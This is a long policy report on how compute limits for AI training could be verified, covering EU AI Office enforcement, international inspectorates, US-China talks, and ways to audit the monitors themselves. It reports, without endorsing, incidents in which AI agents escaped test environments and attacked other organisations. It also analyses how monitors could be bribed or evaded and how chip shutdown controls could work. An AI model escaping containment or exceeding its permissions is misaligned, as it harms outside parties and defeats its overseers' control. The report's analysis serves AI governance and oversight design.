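The European Commission's AI Office has much greater legal powers than CAISI or AISI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

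A company that ignores a request for information, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is more than the $500 million the operator in the collusion example gained by hiding a run. But if the developer thought it had only a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $120 million, so lying would still be profitable.

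The Office used these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests that the Office sent in late August. One asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

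The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. In Lisbon in November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that, according to Virkkunen, the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

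The Commission may open formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said it planned to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies, because it contains exemptions for research and the incidents happened during internal tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

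The Office can ask how many operations a developer used to train a model, because the Act requires developers to document this, but checking the answer is harder. Mondaq mentions inspections of premises only for cases about AI systems, such as a product that a developer builds on its own model, and not for cases about the models themselves. A developer that understated the number would risk a fine, but the Office would need outside evidence, such as power data or a whistleblower's report, to discover this.

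The European Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That would make it less dependent on companies' claims about what their models can do, but it would not show how the companies used their chips. The EU AI Office may also be too small for its present duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

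| Agency | Can it compel records? | Can it enter premises? | Can it impose fines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | In cases about AI systems, but apparently not models | Yes |
| BIS | Yes | In the United States; abroad it needs cooperation | Yes |
| NRC | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes |

### When the state misuses its access

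A government could also use the power to enter data centres and read their records to spy on people, punish a company or help a competitor. Taps on a data centre's outside connections would record customers' prompts, which can include medical questions, legal advice and political plans. Police or intelligence agencies would have reason to want these prompts.

Government agencies do not always obey legal limits on searches. A US surveillance court found that the FBI had improperly searched a database of foreign communications, intercepted for intelligence purposes, more than 278,000 times over several years. The FBI searched for information on people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested at protests in 2020, among others. An agency that monitors compute could reduce the temptation to misuse its data by keeping hashes and leaving the prompts with the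 operator, as Cankaya's design does.

The government could favour some companies over others even if it never reads a prompt. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days before release, and gave the director of the National Security Agency a leading role. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute supported the order overall but warned that it left the government so much discretion that it could "weaponize" the order against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

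His concern was reasonable. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, and Transformer attributes Burns's removal from CAISI partly to hostility towards his former employer. The later export controls on Anthropic's models were not necessarily a punishment, since Mythos could carry out cyberattacks and a neutral official might have restricted it too. But outsiders cannot easily tell punishment from a real security concern when the agency that tested the model is not allowed to publish its findings. A compute agency that chose its inspections at random and applied published thresholds would find it harder to single out a company.

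Governments may also pass companies' secrets to domestic rivals. In 2018 the US Trade Representative accused Chinese authorities of using licensing and expert review panels to extract technology from foreign companies for the benefit of Chinese ones. China denied forcing companies to hand over technology. American and Chinese laboratories would have similar fears about inspectors from the other country. Even within one country, a government that buys AI from one developer might be tempted to share a competitor's training methods with that developer.

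An agency can also lose secrets to leakers and hackers. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax agency, leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to five years in prison. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and read companies' announcements before publication, which traders used to make at least $4 million. A file describing every large training run in the country would be worth far more to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

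An agency can limit the damage by collecting less. To enforce a FLOP limit, it needs chip-hours, power readings and a sample of the work that it can re-run inside the operator's building. It rarely needs to take the model or the training code off-site. The law could make it a crime for officials to disclose what they see, bar them from passing it to police or trade officials without a court order, and require a permanent record of each time someone opens a company's file.

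## Who could inspect when rival states do not trust each other?

A rival state would have little reason to believe a national agency's findings, even if the agency guarded every file and chose its inspections at random. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an American agency reports that every American data centre has complied. The report may be true, but the agency answers to a government that might gain from a violation, so officials in Beijing cannot tell whether the agency is hiding one.

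No national agency is independent in a dispute between states, because each takes orders from one of the parties. A government usually wants its inspectors to catch a company that breaks a domestic rule, but it may have ordered a treaty violation itself, or may prefer not to know about it. An American report of a hidden training run in China would be no more persuasive than China's own report, because the United States might gain if a false accusation slowed a competitor down.

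### Three kinds of inspector

Arms control treaties have dealt with this problem in three ways:

- The parties inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and checked what left through its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
- The treaty creates a new body. The Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors.
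- The treaty uses an existing body. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states had founded 11 years earlier.

During a research sprint in April 2026, two teams used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to measure how common each model is. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, and *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, both analyse 99 verification mechanisms, meaning separate arrangements for checking compliance. One team says the mechanisms come from 31 agreements and the other says 33, but the percentages that appear in both papers are the same.

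| Who inspects? | Agreements between two states (61 mechanisms) | Agreements among more states (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| A new or existing body | 5% | 47% |

The number of states involved explains part of the difference. Two states that inspect each other need only two inspection arrangements, one in each direction. If 20 states all inspected one another, they would need 380, whereas a single inspectorate would need 20, one for each state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

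Inspectorates also often do the checking when somebody suspects cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that they are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. If each mechanism counts once, challenge verification is used in 9 of the 21 mechanisms that have an inspectorate and 4 of the 78 in which the parties inspect each other.

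These figures show what negotiators agreed on, which may differ from what worked. A treaty that failed because nobody could find an acceptable inspector would not appear in the data. The 99 mechanisms are not 99 independent choices, since each agreement contributes about three on average. A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

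### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and accounted for all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors visited, in buildings they did not enter.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme within months, with help from foreign intelligence and a defector. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

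The IAEA's earlier accounts of declared material had been accurate but had not covered undeclared work. A compute inspectorate that checked only the example site's logs would likewise miss anything the owner ran in other buildings. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to give inspectors more access. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear research and manufacturing, and must let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Inspectors can also take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. With 24 hours' notice, a data centre's operator could stop a forbidden run but could not remove 20,000 chips unnoticed.

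More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally and then stopped in 2021. The IAEA is also a weak precedent for inspecting great powers. The United States and China are both recognised nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors may visit only the facilities that those governments offer. A compute treaty, by contrast, would have to put its strictest checks on these two countries.

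Some of the IAEA's methods could still be useful. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of them and looks for an AI equivalent of each. According to the paper, the agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what other sources reveal, including news reports, scientific papers and photographs. A state that lies in its declaration therefore has to make the lie consistent with evidence it does not control.

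Krawec rates a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as hardly feasible for now, because no central body has the power to demand one. She rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it from chip shipping records, company announcements and patents without any government's consent. The database might point to an undeclared site before any treaty exists, but it would probably reveal more about countries where journalists and planning authorities publish freely.

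### Spies among the inspectors

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its successes included supervising the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But the commission borrowed most of its experts from governments, along with equipment and intelligence.

UNSCOM knowingly used listening equipment from friendly governments to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence services had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's monitoring system without telling the commission. The system was officially meant to send pictures from cameras at suspect sites, but the hidden equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications.

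Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly because it had weapons to hide, but the reports showed that the accusation was partly true. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and UNSCOM never returned. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose staff were UN employees, but inspections did not resume until November 2002.

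Where the spies hid their equipment is the most relevant detail for compute, because network taps and power sensors would need similar links to send their readings out of a data centre. One country might supply most of these devices, and even honest inspectors might not know what was inside them. Cankaya's design for rivals, which uses trusted chips from both sides, is meant to reduce this risk.

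### The removal of José Bustani

A treaty body can employ its own staff and still come under pressure from its members. In 2000, the OPCW's members unanimously reappointed its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Two years later the United States, which paid about a fifth of the organisation's budget, demanded that he leave. It accused him of mismanagement and of taking initiatives without consulting members. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have led to OPCW inspections there and complicated the case for war.

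In April 2002 the members voted to remove him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of those who took part supported his removal, but it passed because abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority. In 2003 an international tribunal for the staff of such organisations ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. It did not reinstate him or determine the American motive.

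OPCW inspectors still went on to verify the destruction of every chemical weapon stockpile that members had declared, the last of which was eliminated in 2023. But any later director knew that angering a large contributor could end their career. Drafters of a compute treaty could reduce this threat by capping each member's share of the budget, collecting contributions several years ahead, and allowing members to dismiss the director only after an independent panel finds misconduct.

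### Could rivals inspect each other?

Mutual inspection does not require impartial inspectors. American inspectors in China and Chinese inspectors in the United States would both want to find violations, and each government would believe its own inspectors. If one side expelled the other's inspectors, it would probably lose its own access in return.

The inspectors at Votkinsk also had to distinguish a missile the treaty banned from a very similar-looking one it allowed, without learning more than necessary about the permitted missile. Compute inspectors would similarly have to distinguish a permitted inference job from a forbidden training run on the same chips.

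When rival states inspect each other, each side's inspectors have a reason to exaggerate violations. If American inspectors reported a violation and China denied it, other countries would have no neutral finding to rely on. Each government would also send people it trusted, including intelligence officers, to inspect its rival's most valuable computers.

States can do some checking without entering each other's territory. The Uppsala data include ten clauses that protect "national technical means", such as surveillance satellites, from interference by the other side, and seven that ban concealment. All of them are in two-state treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a larger AI treaty should also leave such surveillance unobstructed, which would be new. A satellite might find a hot, undeclared building, but it would not reveal what the chips inside were computing.

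### A new inspectorate with automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that two-state exchanges would be insufficient for AI and that the IAEA should not take on the job as an extra duty. They propose a new organisation with three powers:

1. It would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteer.
2. It would inspect sites when the data looked abnormal, when a member asked, or as a routine visit to the largest facilities.
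3. A sufficiently serious anomaly would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state had to make an accusation.

The case for the automatic trigger is that an anomaly in a power reading would start an inspection without any government having to demand one. States rarely demand a formal challenge inspection of a country with a powerful ally. They may fear losing trade, provoking an inspection of their own sites or looking foolish if inspectors find nothing. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection, which is consistent with this argument, though they may also have avoided it because they could settle many questions by consulting each other.

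An automatic trigger needs very accurate data. An inspectorate with 100 inspectors in teams of five, each team making 25 visits a year, could follow up only about 500 of the 3,650 false alarms in the earlier example. Members would argue about which ones it ignored. They would also have to agree on the alarm threshold, and a state that expected to set off alarms would press for a high one.

The proposal borrows from the organisation that prepares to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty. That organisation's worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But an underground explosion sends shock waves across borders even if the government responsible doesn't cooperate. The AI inspectorate would get most of its data from states and companies, so a state with a secret data centre could leave the centre's electricity use out of the figures.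 The state would have less control over satellite images, other countries' customs records and whistleblowers.

### Who can block an inspection?

A state that objects to an inspection may be able to stop it through a vote of the treaty's executive council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 council members vote against it within 12 hours, so stopping one takes 31 votes. Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an on-site inspection needs the support of at least 30 of 51 council members, so it fails if 22 oppose it or abstain. This procedure has never been used because the treaty has not entered into force. An AI treaty with an automatic trigger would work better with the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, because abstentions by nervous members would not block an inspection.

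Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block an inspectorate that depends on the council's approval. In 2015 the council created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed three attempts to extend it in October and November 2017, and it closed. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify those responsible. Russia could not veto that decision because the OPCW is a treaty body with its own voting rules.

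No voting rule can force a country with a large army to admit inspectors. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused. The United States and China could do the same. But other members would see the refusal and could treat it as evidence that the state was hiding something.

### A data centre on neutral ground

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes several verification arrangements that states could combine, but takes no position on whether they need an international institution. A rival state or an international body could examine data centres itself, which is called direct verification. It could also verify indirectly, by examining whether each country's own regulator applies the agreed rules, as international bodies already do in civil aviation and finance. States could also send groups of experts to assess each other, a practice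 called peer certification.

The inspected state will usually prefer indirect checks because they protect its secrets, and the inspecting state will prefer direct ones because they are more reliable. Indirect checks are probably adequate when a government wants its companies to comply but lacks the skill or money to enforce the rules. They are much weaker when the government itself might be cheating, because they rely on its regulator, which would be involved in the cheating.

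Rival states could also build and guard a neutral data centre together, ideally in a third country. Each state's own data centres would produce hashes of their work. The state would later bring the matching records to the neutral centre, where test programs would examine them and release only a verdict. Both sides could inspect the programs, but the inspecting side could keep some test questions secret so that nobody could prepare for them. Each side might reserve the right to wipe the computers if it feared an attack.

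The host country could still seize the centre. Putting centres in several countries would stop any one host from threatening to shut down the whole system. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that states could also move some of their ordinary AI computing to neutral centres, so that a state that abandoned the treaty would risk losing the chips it used there. A government that sees AI as essential to its security would probably resist the move because of that risk.

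Nobody has publicly solved the security problems of such a centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that verification hardware is particularly attractive when no third party has everyone's trust. But experts disagree widely about whether hardware can verify compliance between states. Optimists estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

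Armed forces may be unwilling to tell a rival where their chips are. One speculative solution, from *Verification for International AI Governance*, is to put a small data centre in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal it, and its owner would move it to a secret location while it kept sending proof that nobody had opened it. The rival could try to locate the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and seeing when the container's sensors reacted. Less precise sensors would reduce that risk but might also miss tampering.

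### Paying inspectors and keeping secrets

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Few companies compete to hire chemical weapons inspectors, but an expert in AI training would have many other offers.

The total cost would be small compared with the price of the chips. An inspectorate could hire 100 engineers at $1 million each for $100 million a year. If it covered 100 sites with 20,000 chips each, that would be $50 per chip, or less than 0.2% of the $30,000 price used earlier. Governments may object more to paying international officials many times what they pay their own ministers. An inspectorate that cannot afford experts will have to borrow them from governments, as UNSCOM did, or from AI companies, and accept their divided loyalties.

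The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years' service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say drives experienced people away. American nuclear inspectors may spend seven years at one plant and then move to another, so their agency keeps their experience. An AI inspectorate could copy the American rule and rotate its staff between sites and countries.

Protecting secrets would make recruitment even harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection. This is reasonable in a chemical plant, where inspectors are looking for chemicals, but in a data centre it would hide the evidence, so inspectors would need access to at least some of the computing records.

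Software could do most of that work, and *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes reserving human assessors for cases that the software cannot settle. They would work inside the neutral centre and report only whether the records comply. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine confidential source code in tightly controlled rooms, which suggests that companies will accept some supervised access.

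A treaty might bar the assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards, to keep them from passing on what they had seen. In an extreme case, they might have to live and work in isolation for years, which *Verification for International AI Governance* considers unworkable in most situations. Such restrictions would keep assessors out of the best-paid jobs, so the inspectorate would have to offer even higher salaries or generous pensions.

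### What have Washington and Beijing discussed?

The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but neither government has publicly announced any arrangement for checking the other's data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed later that month to continue the dialogue and create a channel for warnings about serious incidents. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round would take place on 27 November.

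In a speech on the dialogue that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing test methods could help the two sides agree later on which tests a neutral data centre should run, but it does not give either side a right to test the other's models.

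After the November talks in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Such a promise would be harder for an outsider to check than a compute limit, because it concerns how commanders use a system rather than how many chips they have.

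The warning channel depends on each government reporting its own incidents. States have a poor record of reporting consistently during major health emergencies, even though World Health Organization rules require it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*. Governments may also lack the information they would need to report. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that several Chinese agencies share oversight of AI. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take both countries a long time.

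The two governments also disagree about international bodies. China's foreign ministry said the country wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. That makes a new international inspectorate unlikely while he is president. Mutual inspection might be easier for him to accept because it would not put an international organisation in charge of American companies. But China has not said it would admit American inspectors.

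Researchers are exploring what the United States and China could verify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from past cooperation and argues that verification could let the two countries work together on more AI risks. Each government could also prepare on its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends that states track AI chips and keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment. A government that built data centres beside such equipment would later have a good reason to turn inspectors away, even if it had never broken the compute rule.

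## Who checks the monitor, and who may act on its findings?

Whoever monitors compute could be bribed, deceived or put under political pressure, so the monitor seems to need a second monitor, which would need a third, and so on. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem about husbands who set guards over their wives but had nobody to guard the guards.

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) argued that the chain of guards can be finite because guards can watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This works only if being watched makes each guard behave honestly.

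The earlier bribery example shows how demanding that condition is. The monitor had a 20% chance of being exposed, so any bribe above $6 million was worth taking. Suppose two honest colleagues now watch her, and each has a 50% chance of noticing. Her chance of exposure rises to 80%, and the bribe needed rises to $18 million. But if both colleagues have already taken bribes, the amount falls back to $6 million. The operator could then bribe all three monitors for $18 million, the same amount needed to bribe one monitor with honest colleagues.

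Hurwicz accepted that a law-abiding person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else cheats. A circle can therefore be stable whether its members are all honest or all corrupt, and it may take an outsider to move it from one state to the other. His outsiders include voters who remove corrupt officials, people whose ethics rule out corruption, and ambitious officials. In one of his examples, inspectors took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that also advanced their careers. Voters can't read chip logs, so outsiders who check a compute monitor need other sources of evidence.

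### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and must publish a report on each. Its main measure, the deficiency rate, is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion.

*Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) reports that the rate for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. It fell again to 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which the firm attributed to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

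The other possibility is that the inspector became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to contest it privately, so the board or the SEC could have removed findings without the public knowing. The post calls this explanation speculative, but calculates that such a large fall in the Big Four's rate would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times.

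Inspectors still found many faults outside the Big Four. In 2025 they found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected. The difference could reflect a real improvement at the Big Four, but it could also reflect leniency towards the firms with the most political influence.

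The board selects audits largely by risk, so the rates are not industry averages. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that a company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) says in its report on Deloitte. These inspections are good at finding careless work that leaves traces in the auditor's files. They are less likely to reveal that a client deceived an auditor whose paperwork is complete.

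A body that inspects compute auditors could make its results easier to interpret by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after audit firms objected. It could also test the firms each year on cases with known answers. If a firm's deficiency rate fell while its test score stayed the same, that would be a reason to check whether the inspector had lowered its own standards.

### Planting violations

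A covert test measures a monitor's miss rate directly, because the testers know what they planted. In 2015 undercover investigators tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through American airport checkpoints. Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials cited in ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*.

Testifying to Congress as inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, Roth (2015, *TSA*) could not confirm a figure because the results were classified. He described tests at eight airports, while ABC News referred to dozens, so the two accounts may not cover exactly the same tests. His testers were auditors with no special training, and their results were consistent at every airport. They found failures in equipment, procedures and human judgment, with "layers of security simply missing".

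The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, already knew about the problem because its internal tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Roth also told Congress that baggage screening had not improved between 2009 and 2014, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the TSA still had no timetable for dealing with vulnerabilities that covert tests exposed.

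CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that Homeland Security had let only 13 people see a key finding from a later round of tests, and none of them were TSA leaders. Nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, the TSA had not sent the formal response due within 90 days. A covert test of a compute monitor should therefore come with a deadline for a response, and the results should also go to a legislative committee that the agency cannot exclude.

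Testing the monitor with a planted full run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A disguised training job on 2,000 chips for one day would cost only $96,000 and would be twice the 5% measurement error in the earlier example. At a cloud provider, testers could rent the chips as ordinary customers, without the provider or the monitor knowing about the test.

If the monitor caught all of 30 planted jobs, at a total cost of about $3 million, the testers could be 95% confident that its miss rate for that kind of job was below 10%. They would need about 300 jobs, costing $29 million, to show that it was below 1%. They would learn little from the result about tricks they had not thought of.

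### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A monitor may delete an old alarm or change its date to hide a mistake. A method from website security can expose such changes. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The hacker created false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used one to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted certificates from any approved company, so Google had no easy way to discover a false one in its name.

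Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that accept new entries but reveal any change to old ones. Major browsers now reject most certificates that come without proof of submission to these logs. Each log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, so changing an old entry also changes the final hash. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular certificate is in a log of a million entries, and a similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

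Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found one that the security company Symantec had issued for google.com without permission.

A compute monitor could publish a hash of every alarm, every decision to close an alarm and every version of its software, while keeping the underlying records private. It would need to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could discover a simple "pass" or "fail" by hashing both words and comparing the results with the published hash.

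Such a log would expose deleted or backdated entries, but not entries that were false from the start or alarms that an inspector never recorded. A dishonest log-keeper could also show different versions to different people, so observers would have to compare the final hashes they received. A compute log would also need readers with the staff and motive to search for false entries, as Google had for false certificates.

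### Inspectors general and courts

An inspector general investigates a government agency from the inside and reports to both the agency's head and the legislature. The job depends on access to records. In 2015 Justice Department lawyers argued that American inspectors general were not always entitled to "all records", even though the law used those words. Roth objected that this let the people being audited decide what to disclose. Congress strengthened the right of access the following year.

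Inspectors general have less protection against dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Eight of them sued, and a federal judge ruled their dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general for a compute agency would be safer if a court had to approve any dismissal in advance.

Courts are more independent of the agency and can overturn its decisions, but they act only when someone brings a case. A wrongly accused operator has good reason to sue, while one that got away with a hidden run will keep quiet, so appeals correct false alarms but not misses. The agency might even flag fewer cases to avoid losing in court. To balance this, an inspector general should be able to ask for a review when the agency clears an operator.

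### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that builders, maintenance workers, suppliers and finance staff may also know about a hidden data centre. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If the operator can limit the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%.

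An ordinary hotline may not be safe, because a state or company could watch employees or tamper with their computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the monitor. All visits would last the same length of time, so a whistleblower would not stand out. Employees could also check the operator's declarations about their work, which would help someone who had noticed an inconsistency without realising it was evidence of a violation.

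The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. A 10% reward on a $500 million fine would be $50 million, enough to make honest reporting more profitable than taking the bribe in the bribery example. Large rewards could tempt people to make false accusations, so the agency should pay only when other evidence confirms the report.

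The scheme would also need to accept reports about the monitor. A junior auditor who saw her manager delete a finding would need someone outside the audit firm to report it to, and an agency's staff should be able to go directly to the inspector general or a legislative committee.

### Matching the check to the monitor

| Check | Monitoring software | Private audit firms | Government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
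| Outside inspection | Can find faults in the code and the rule it applies | Useful while the inspector stays independent | Depends on a legislature or outside body with access |
| Covert tests | Cheap to repeat after each update | Reveal carelessness and some collusion | Reveal weaknesses, but the agency may ignore them |
| Append-only logs | Show which version was running | Show when a finding changed | Show who closed an alarm or opened a file |
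| Inspectors general | Reach it through the agency that uses it | May reach firms with government contracts | Strong access, but weak job security in the US |
| Courts | Need the data and a list of known defects | Can award damages for false reports | Can reverse penalties, but rarely correct silence |
| Whistleblowers | Programmers and installers | Staff who see altered findings | Staff who see political pressure |

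Covert tests are probably the best check on software, because testers can run thousands of cases on a copy without warning anyone. For private firms, a regulator could combine repeat measurements like Gujarat's back-checks with the power to revoke a licence. Neither is enough for an agency that suppresses unwelcome results, so its records have to go to people it does not control.

### Who should be able to switch the chips off?

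The monitor should collect evidence of violations, but a separate panel should judge it and a third office should carry out the penalty. A body with all three powers can protect its own mistakes at every stage, as the Post Office did when it investigated postmasters, prosecuted them and collected the money. A monitor that keeps the fines has a reason to find violations, and one that would have to defend an expensive shutdown may prefer not to report any. Dividing the work takes longer, and each body needs a deadline so that it can't ignore the findings passed to it.

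Chips that run only with the monitor's permission would combine detection and punishment in a single device. Whoever controlled the permissions could switch off a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and each has an independent 5% chance of having its key stolen in any year. If any one key were enough to disable the chips, the chance that a thief could disable them would be about 23% a year. If it took three keys, the chance would be about 0.1%.

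The rule has to apply to the right decision. If the chips stop whenever a permission expires, and all five bodies must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut the site by refusing. If three signatures are enough to renew, the chips stop only when at least three bodies refuse.

A less dangerous design lets the monitor see which chips are running but not shut them off. In a version that Baker and colleagues describe, a few chips belonging to the operator's side approve all requests from other chips to keep running, and the monitor watches everything sent to and from these approval chips. The monitor would therefore learn about chips at an undeclared site. The operator would still need backup approval chips in a secure place, in case someone sabotaged the first set.

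### One alarm, from flag to appeal

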